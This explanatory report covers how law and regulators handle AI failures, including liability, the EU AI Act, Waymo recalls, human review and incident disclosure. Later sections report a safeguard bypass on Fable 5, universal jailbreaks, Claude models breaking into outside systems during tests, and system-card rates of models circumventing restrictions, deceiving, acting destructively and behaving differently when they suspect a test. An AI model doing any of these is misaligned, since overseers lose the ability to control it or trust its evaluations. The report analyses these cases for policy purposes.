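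Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety, and that parts of it are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took the same view at a summit in Dublin that month. The centre-right is also divided. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German on the centre-right, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

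Van Sparrentak's charger is a weak example, because the new directive will treat a dangerous AI product much like a dangerous charger. Her point about testing is stronger, because a maker is exempt if it proves it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it. Kokalari is right that more rules would overlap with the AI Act, which companies are still learning to follow. But fines under the act do not go to victims, so it cannot replace a right to compensation.

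Without a new law, calling a failure "inherent" will still do much to help makers defend ordinary negligence claims, and a European who loses money or reputation because of a hallucination may face the same difficulty as Walters.

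## Deployment rules: repair it, limit it or withdraw it

Liability law decides who pays after a chatbot has given someone a dangerous dose. Deployment rules decide earlier whether a company may offer the chatbot at all, for which uses and with what precautions. Governments write some of these rules, and companies write others for themselves. Each kind fits a particular view of the failure:

| Rule | View of the failure | Example |
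|---|---|---|
| Repair before release | The maker can remove it | A chatbot stays off the market until it stops inventing doses |
| Acceptable rate | It will continue, but people can tolerate a certain amount | A chatbot may get one dose in 100,000 wrong |
| Limits on use or powers | It will continue, but does little harm in some settings | An assistant may read email but not send it |
| Human checking | It will continue, but a person will catch it | A pharmacist approves every dose |
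| Withdrawal | Nobody can yet make it rare or harmless enough | The company takes the chatbot off the market |

A regulator that misclassifies a failure may choose the wrong rule. If it demands a complete repair of an inherent limit, it effectively bans the product. A maker has no reason to fix all of a fixable bug's errors if the regulator sets a tolerable error rate that allows some of them.

### Ten thousand errors a day

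A chatbot that gives ten million answers a day and gets one in every 1,000 wrong makes 10,000 errors a day. A lawyer who asks it ten questions a day would get a wrong answer about once every 100 days. Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on several things besides the rate itself.

One is how much harm an error does. If one error in 10,000 injures somebody, this chatbot injures one person a day, but if it only suggests advertising slogans, it may injure nobody. Another is what people would use instead. If they would otherwise consult a source that is wrong five times in 1,000, the chatbot spares them 40,000 errors a day.

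Where the errors fall also matters. Suppose 1% of the questions are about infant doses, and all the errors are in those answers. The overall error rate is still one in 1,000, but the chatbot gets one infant dose in ten wrong. A regulator that looked only at the overall rate would miss this.

Low error rates also take many tests to verify. To be 95% confident that a chatbot errs less than once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs 2,995 answers in a row without an error, because 0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million. The test questions have to resemble the ones people will ask.

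### Acceptable risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines several kinds of rule, including outright bans on some uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned uses, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the prediction of whether an individual will commit a crime. Raji and colleagues had called a related task, inferring criminality from a face, conceptually impossible. The Act's recitals question the scientific basis of emotion recognition, so that ban rests partly on a judgement that the technology doesn't work. Other bans apply however well the technology works. The newest, which takes effect in December 2026, covers apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

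The Act allows "high-risk" systems subject to conditions. Such systems include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps judges interpret the law. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on how it is used, so a chatbot that finds precedents for a judge could be high-risk, while the same chatbot in a lawyer's office probably isn't.

Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The maker must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must eliminate or reduce them through design "as far as technically feasible", add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need. The risk that remains must be "acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

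Under Article 9, a maker must remove a fixable bug even if it is rare. That requirement does not mention cost, unlike Hand's formula in American law. An inherent limit can stay if the remaining risk is acceptable. Each hazard must pass separately, so the maker of the chatbot in the infant-dose example could not rely on its good average performance.

One paragraph of Article 9 confines the article to risks that a maker can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. A maker might therefore argue that the article does not cover an inherent limit. The argument would rarely succeed, because a maker that cannot eliminate a failure can usually still mitigate it, for example by having the system decline certain requests.

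Article 9 doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, but in practice it is usually the maker. The standard route to market for the listed high-risk uses is an assessment based on the maker's own internal controls (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). An outside assessor typically takes part when the AI belongs to a regulated product such as a medical device. The maker must still set its test thresholds in advance, so it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

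### Who fixes the "appropriate" level

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The maker must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The maker must also take measures, suited to the risks, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among these attacks. The article does not require a system that nobody can fool, which no maker of image classifiers could supply.

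Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not attach a number to "appropriate". It requires the Commission only to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a maker that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

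The Act also requires makers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, which changes. A regulator that required image classifiers to match the best on RobustBench would have had to raise the required accuracy under attack by 30 points between 2018 and 2024. But even the state of the art may not be good enough. A classifier that gets a quarter of attacked images wrong would be a poor choice for guarding a door, even if nobody sells a better one. Its maker would meet a standard based on the best available classifier but still fail Article 9, because the residual risk would be unacceptable.

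None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of a package to simplify EU law, came into force on July 27, 2026, and moved those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to readiness, but the final text set fixed dates instead, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Companies can now plan, but the duty to reach an "appropriate" level will begin even if nobody has agreed how to measure it.

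### How a vehicle recall works

American regulators have dealt with faults shared by thousands of identical products since 1966, when Congress gave them authority over vehicle defects. Under federal law, a fault in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials is a safety defect if it creates an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident.

The law doesn't define "unreasonable" with a number. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to safety. Because the court compared wheels with other wheels, a truck with an excellent overall crash record could still have defective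 wheels.

A vehicle maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA, the federal regulator. It must then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, at no cost to the owner. Recall law therefore presumes that some remedy exists. If engineers could not repair a defect, the maker would have to take the vehicles back.

The duty to report a defect starts before anyone has a repair, as GM had to accept in its 2014 settlement over the ignition switch, but NHTSA still expects a repair to follow. In spring 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled cars that might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where the cars could go in bad weather and updated their maps. NHTSA (2026) listed "Remedy Not Supplied" in its reply and required Waymo to describe a remedy in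 an amended report.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo has issued at least five recalls since December 2025. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Every affected car had already received new software. Another recall, over closed freeway lanes, was much harder to finish.

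On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

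Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive themselves on freeways. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since they shared the same software. Waymo was still developing the remedy when it filed its first report on June 12 (NHTSA, 2026). The finished update made cars better at recognising construction zones, gave these zones more priority, and slowed cars that detected they might be in one. Waymo also had its remote staff give more help to cars that had entered one. Freeway rides resumed on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29.

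The recall was successful by the usual measures, as it was completed in three weeks without a visit to a garage, but the update was clearly not a general fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. The update may have reduced the rate of incidents, but nobody can calculate the rate without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

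California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV stressed that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, a decision for which Potter gives the same background in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

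Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before filing the notice. The other was for closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy at the end of November. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

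### A safe fleet with a dangerous defect

Waymo's cars have a very good average record. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers.

That record is consistent with the recalls. The reported closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so they don't affect the 82% reduction in injury crashes, and the analysis ended in June, before the latest incidents. Even if closed lanes had caused some injury crashes, repairing the fault might have changed the figure little. An 82% reduction means that Waymo's cars would have 180 injury crashes over a distance in which comparable human drivers would have 1,000. If closed lanes had caused ten of those 180, a complete repair would have raised the reduction only to 83%.

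The incidents were rare. Fortune reported that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, which would be almost three million over the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Eleven incidents in that time is about one per 260,000 rides, though the rate per freeway ride must be higher. The DMV acted because the cars kept making the same dangerous mistake in places where people work on foot, after Waymo had said it was fixed. Construction workers also mostly just bear the remaining risk, whereas passengers get a ride that is safer on average in exchange for it.

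If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban may still put passengers who return to human drivers there in more danger. The 82% figure doesn't show whether the cars are safer on freeways, because it covers all roads and Waymo offered freeway rides in only some of its cities. A regulator would need a separate figure for freeways, and would have to decide how to weigh many small reductions in risk for passengers against a risk to workers that Waymo may be able to remove.

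Nobody yet knows whether the closed-lane failure is a bug that the next update will fix or a lasting weakness of the present system. Human drivers usually stay out of closed lanes, so the failure is not inherent in driving. The DMV could act without knowing which it was, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Similarly, an assistant that cannot send data out cannot forward stolen messages. Limits on use work under either classification, and a regulator can lift them if a repair succeeds.

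### Banks and models that are expected to err

Bank regulators have long assumed that some model errors will remain. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks in a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, that even skilled modelling and thorough checking could not eliminate the risk of relying on such models. It therefore advised them to limit how they used a model, monitor its results and supplement it with other information.

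The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It replaces that letter but keeps its approach, and accepts that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous checks. How closely a bank should supervise a model depends on the model's purpose and on its "exposure", meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. If a model underestimates losses by two percentage points, the bank loses $20,000 more than expected on a $1 million trial portfolio and $20 million more on a $1 billion one. Only the larger portfolio might justify a second model or a committee of independent experts.

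The regulators expect banks to test a model before first using it, compare its predictions with what later happens, and consider adjusting or rebuilding it if the results drift outside limits the bank has set. In an emergency, a bank may use a model before testing is complete, but with tighter limits. The regulators also warn that a sound and accurate model can be very risky if a bank misapplies it. Emily Bender made a similar point about chatbots.

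A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although its approach seems suited to handling hallucination. Banks must decide on suitable controls for these systems themselves. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not the chatbot that explains the score to a customer. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

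There are good reasons to hesitate before extending the guidance to chatbots. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but it has no comparable record of whether each sentence from a chatbot was true. A chatbot also produces no single number that a bank can adjust by a safety margin. The guidance itself is limited, since it mainly covers banks with more than $30 billion in assets and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

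### How many errors a reviewer catches

Companies and regulators often rely on human review to catch failures that nobody can remove. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight, and warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Human review can itself fail, as when a lawyer responsible for checking an AI system's output files a precedent that the system invented.

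Rare errors are especially hard to notice. In an experiment from 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. The rarer the tools were, the larger the share that people missed:

| Images containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
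| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The last column follows from the first two. If errors in a chatbot's answers were like the tools in these images, a more accurate chatbot would make its reviewers less effective, as Li and colleagues feared. But fewer errors would get past the reviewers, because the number of errors would fall faster than the reviewers' performance. In this experiment, at least, the accuracy paradox did not make improvement harmful.

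Some of the misses may also have been slips. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people rarely missed rare targets in a similar task if they could correct the answer they had just given. A company could let reviewers reopen a case, though this would help less when a reviewer believes the wrong answer.

That danger is greater when people see the machine's answer before forming their own. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms for signs of cancer after seeing ratings they thought came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

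An AI's wrong suggestion helps to cause the reviewer's mistake, so a reviewer who is right 80% of the time can catch far fewer than 80% of the AI's errors. If the reviewer catches only 20% of them, a 1% error rate falls to 0.8%, not to the 0.2% a company might expect.

Better procedures can reduce the problem. Reviewers could record their own answer before seeing the machine's. They could also check specific facts, such as whether a cited judgment exists, instead of judging whether the answer looks right. Airport security software adds fake weapons to some X-ray images so that screeners see weapons more often and supervisors know how many they catch. A company could plant known errors among a chatbot's answers for the same purpose. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on surveillance cameras, the AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. If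 each independently misses 30% of false matches, both will miss 9%, but a convincing false match might well fool both.

Volume also limits human review. At one minute per answer, checking ten million answers a day would take more than 20,000 people on eight-hour shifts. If the chatbot made 10,000 errors and reviewers missed 30%, 3,000 would still reach users. Human review is therefore realistic mainly for small numbers of important decisions, where reviewers have time and an independent way to check. In those settings, a company should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before counting review as a safeguard.

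### Anthropic's pause

The companies that build the most capable models also have their own deployment rules. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until its filters against misuse improve. It also delayed its next model by six weeks.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not expect a complete repair. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. The pause is therefore closer to a rule that allows release at an acceptable failure rate than to one that requires repair first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism about AI without arguing for it.

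An acceptable-rate rule has to specify the rate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, which sets no fixed level because both can change. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic decides whether it has met that condition, and an outsider could not tell whether the company had met it or relaxed it.

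Anthropic could state a release condition that others could check. For example, it could release a model only if outside experts had searched for 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak and the filters refused fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary requests. The first requirement would use the kind of measure that the UK's AI Security Institute already publishes, and the second would prevent the company from passing by blocking nearly everything. The condition might be badly chosen, but critics could dispute its specific thresholds.

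Amodei's proposals for legislation include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, as well as evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The evaluators could report whether the filters had improved, but they too would need a definition of "improved".

### A forced withdrawal

Anthropic had been forced to withdraw two models earlier in the year. On June 12 it received an order from the US government barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

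The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report Anthropic's account that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write related code. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined its legal basis, so this explanation comes mainly from Anthropic. Whittaker's *The US government’s Anthropic models ban was never about an AI jailbreak* (2026) rejects this explanation. But Anthropic then worked with the government to develop a repair aimed at the reported bypass, which suggests that the safeguard weakness was at least part of the reason for the order.

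The severity of the weakness is also disputed. Anthropic said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and a cybersecurity executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared towards attacks. But attackers look for vulnerabilities too, so a request that is routine for a defender can also be useful to an attacker.

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The few remaining answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Requests that the filter blocks go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Both models returned on July 1.

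The repair was a patch for one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The government accepted the patch together with Anthropic's promises to work on security procedures and report malicious activity. It evidently did not insist on a general fix. If it had, it could not have allowed any comparable model back on the market, since the AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. In the letter that lifted the restriction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not specify how serious another bypass would have to be for him to do so.

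## What must be disclosed to users and regulators

A regulator can restrict or withdraw a product only if it finds out how the product fails. Lawmakers have therefore created two kinds of disclosure duty. An incident-reporting duty requires a company to describe a particular event to an authority, while a duty to disclose limitations requires it to tell customers or the public what the product tends to get wrong.

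Incident reporting suits a fixable bug, which starts on some date, has a cause and ends with a repair. In both California and New York, incident reports must include the date of the incident. An inherent limit has no such date, so it belongs in the product description. A failure that keeps happening at a low rate can be left out of both.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day, and one in 100,000 contains a dangerous dose. That makes 100 dangerous answers a day. If one in 1,000 of those puts somebody in hospital, the chatbot injures about 36 people a year. Each injury looks like an isolated accident to the hospital that treats it, and the company may never hear of it. The company can truthfully say that 99.999% of answers contain no dangerous dose. To work out the number of injuries from that percentage, people would also need to know how many answers the chatbot gives and what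 users do with the wrong ones.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on condition that they receive written warnings about its limitations and do not let it decide the sentence (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Judges know that the tool has limits, but not how often those limits have affected a sentence, because, as Rost notes, no systematic procedure exists for reporting or investigating errors in such software.

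### Serious incidents in Europe

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to report "serious incidents". These are malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The maker must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty takes effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

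Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

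If a chatbot invented a dose that damaged someone's liver, that would be a serious incident under either duty, and the word "indirectly" should cover cases where a doctor relied on the answer. But someone first has to connect the injury to the chatbot. A wrong dose that the user notices in time is not reportable, and a jailbreak is reportable only if it leads to serious harm or a breach of rights.

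### Fifty people in a single incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

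- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this don't count.

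A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

Injuries from an invented dose would not qualify, even if the 36 in the example rose to 500, because they happen one at a time and a wrong answer is not one of the three listed acts. A lawyer could argue that a hallucination is a "loss of control", which neither law defines, but that would stretch the phrase a long way.

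Jailbreaks are closer to what the legislators had in mind, but if a user gets a model to write instructions for a biological weapon, the developer normally doesn't have to report it until harm follows. Both laws require notice within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. Developers would therefore not have to report the universal jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute has found or, if Anthropic's account is right, the Fable 5 bypass.

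| Law | Deadline | Is a harmful hallucination reportable? | Is a jailbreak reportable? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Yes, if the harm is serious | Only if serious harm or a breach of rights follows | Depends partly on national law |
| AI Act, most advanced models | "Without undue delay" | Yes, if the harm is serious | Only if serious harm or a breach of rights follows | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
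| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | No | Only if catastrophic harm follows | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | Only if catastrophic harm follows | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. New York is nevertheless preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal for developers on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

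The public will see little of what developers report to California and New York. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A hospital choosing between two models could not use the summaries to find out which developer had the worse record.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against prescribing particular safeguards. But a reporting law also has to define what companies must report, and these definitions leave out the failures users encounter most often.

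### Audits and periodic reports

Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, is another law on frontier models, so it is unlikely to make ordinary hallucinations reportable. It mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can ask how often a safeguard fails without waiting for an incident.

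American drug law handles constant, low-rate harm with two kinds of report. A drug's maker must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days about any side effect that is serious and not on the label. It reports known side effects every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would report a new kind of dangerous answer immediately and the known kinds as a running count. California already requires something like this for catastrophic risks from large developers' internal use of their own models. The developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of these risks, by default every three months.

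### When the clock starts

If a disclosure deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, its timing depends on how thoroughly the company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January 2026, until at least August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

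These cases probably did not meet the state definitions. But if the January case had qualified, California's 15-day reporting period would have begun about seven months after the event. For a company that kept no transcripts, the period might never have begun. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) closes one loophole by starting its 72-hour period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even without a formal decision. Both states make large developers publish how they identify incidents, but neither sets a minimum amount of searching for them.

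### Who learns about known limits

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an error rate. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the known circumstances that could affect that level, and the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This applies whether or not the maker could have removed the failure. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a hospital would learn how often its triage software is wrong, but its patients might not. Article 13 takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, and it will not cover a general chatbot.

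Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. According to EUbusiness, chatbots must now tell users that they are dealing with AI. The person who needs the information therefore gets less of it than the company does. For example, the company behind a medicines app receives a description of the model's limits, but someone who asks the app about a painkiller may be told only that the answer comes from AI.

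SB 53 requires even less disclosure about everyday errors, and a developer could comply without mentioning hallucination. Developers must publish a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar details, and large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

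SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that patched one weapons-related jailbreak and announced a general fix would be taking a legal risk. Calling jailbreaks an unsolved problem would be safer. Optimistic forecasts about hallucination, like Sam Altman's in 2023, carry no such risk under SB 53.

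### The RISE Act's exchange

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors their products make when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model's design specifications, and give professionals documentation of the model's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses. The developer would have to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first.

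Under the bill, a developer that had documented its chatbot's tendency to invent court cases would be protected from liability if a lawyer cited one in a filing. The lawyer would be responsible to the client. A good argument for this is that the lawyer is paid to check citations and can do so in minutes. Documentation might also help lawyers choose the more reliable product, which would reward developers for improving reliability.

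That benefit depends on what the documentation contains. A statement that a model "may invent citations" is true of every model, so it doesn't help a lawyer choose one. If the bill required error rates on a common test, buyers could compare products. Without that requirement, a developer would have much less financial reason to add a cheap safeguard, such as checking each citation against a database, because disclosing the failure would protect it from liability just as well. EU product liability law gives makers no such protection.

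The exchange would also be voluntary, so a developer could withhold embarrassing information and accept the risk of being sued. Clients, who bear the loss if their lawyer can't pay, would have no say in the arrangement and might never see the documentation.

### System cards and the line on the screen

Developers publish much more in system cards, the reports on a model's testing that usually accompany its release. California and New York both accept a system card as the required disclosure. Some cards include figures a buyer would want, such as error rates. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of the new reasoning model's answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3.

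Figures for failed safeguards are harder to interpret because readers have to work out which of the conditions behind them resemble their own use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) covers a model released to selected users in April. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Over ten million responses, those rates would allow up to 1,000 circumventions and 20 clear deceptions. In a separate test of destructive actions, testers wrote the beginning of the model's work for it, and it behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for an earlier model, Opus 4.6.

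Sometimes a developer doesn't trust its own test results. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of how a smaller model behaves when it works autonomously, but leaves out the full results of one set, which tried to provoke blackmail and other extreme behaviour. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was poor evidence of what it would do in a real situation. Rost argues that disclosure works well when the obstacle is a trade secret, but much less well when a system behaves differently under evaluation. In the second case, a developer can publish everything it knows and still leave readers unsure how the system will behave in use.

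Users see hardly any of this on the screen. In a line below ChatGPT's text box, OpenAI now tells them that ChatGPT can make mistakes and advises them to check important information. OpenAI has shortened this notice since the events of the *Walters* case, and it shows the same notice whether the user asks for the capital of France or a stranger's birthday.

### Do warnings change what people check?

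Experiments suggest that warnings can help, depending on their wording and timing. Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people a mix of genuine and hallucinated answers. Those warned about hallucination were better at spotting the false content and were not noticeably more suspicious of the true content.

Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2024) gave 400 people difficult reasoning and estimation problems along with advice from a language model, and tested several interventions, including a disclaimer. With these interventions, people followed wrong advice less often, but they generally did not get better at telling when to rely on the model.

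Warnings attached to particular answers look more promising. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them see answers from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right themselves. An impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect.

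All three experiments were short, but a regular user sees the same line hundreds of times. In a 2015 brain-imaging study of computer security warnings, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that visual processing of a warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it.

People also have a sensible reason to ignore a general warning. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a user who checks everything will make about 1,000 checks for each error found. Suppose instead that the chatbot flagged the 1% of answers with the lowest confidence, and that these included half of the errors. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 1,000, and 50 of those would be wrong, so users who checked the flagged answers would find one error for every 20 checks. The other 50 errors would go unflagged, and users might trust those answers more because they had no flag. A developer would have to measure both effects before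 claiming that the flags made its product safer.

### The Philadelphia tip

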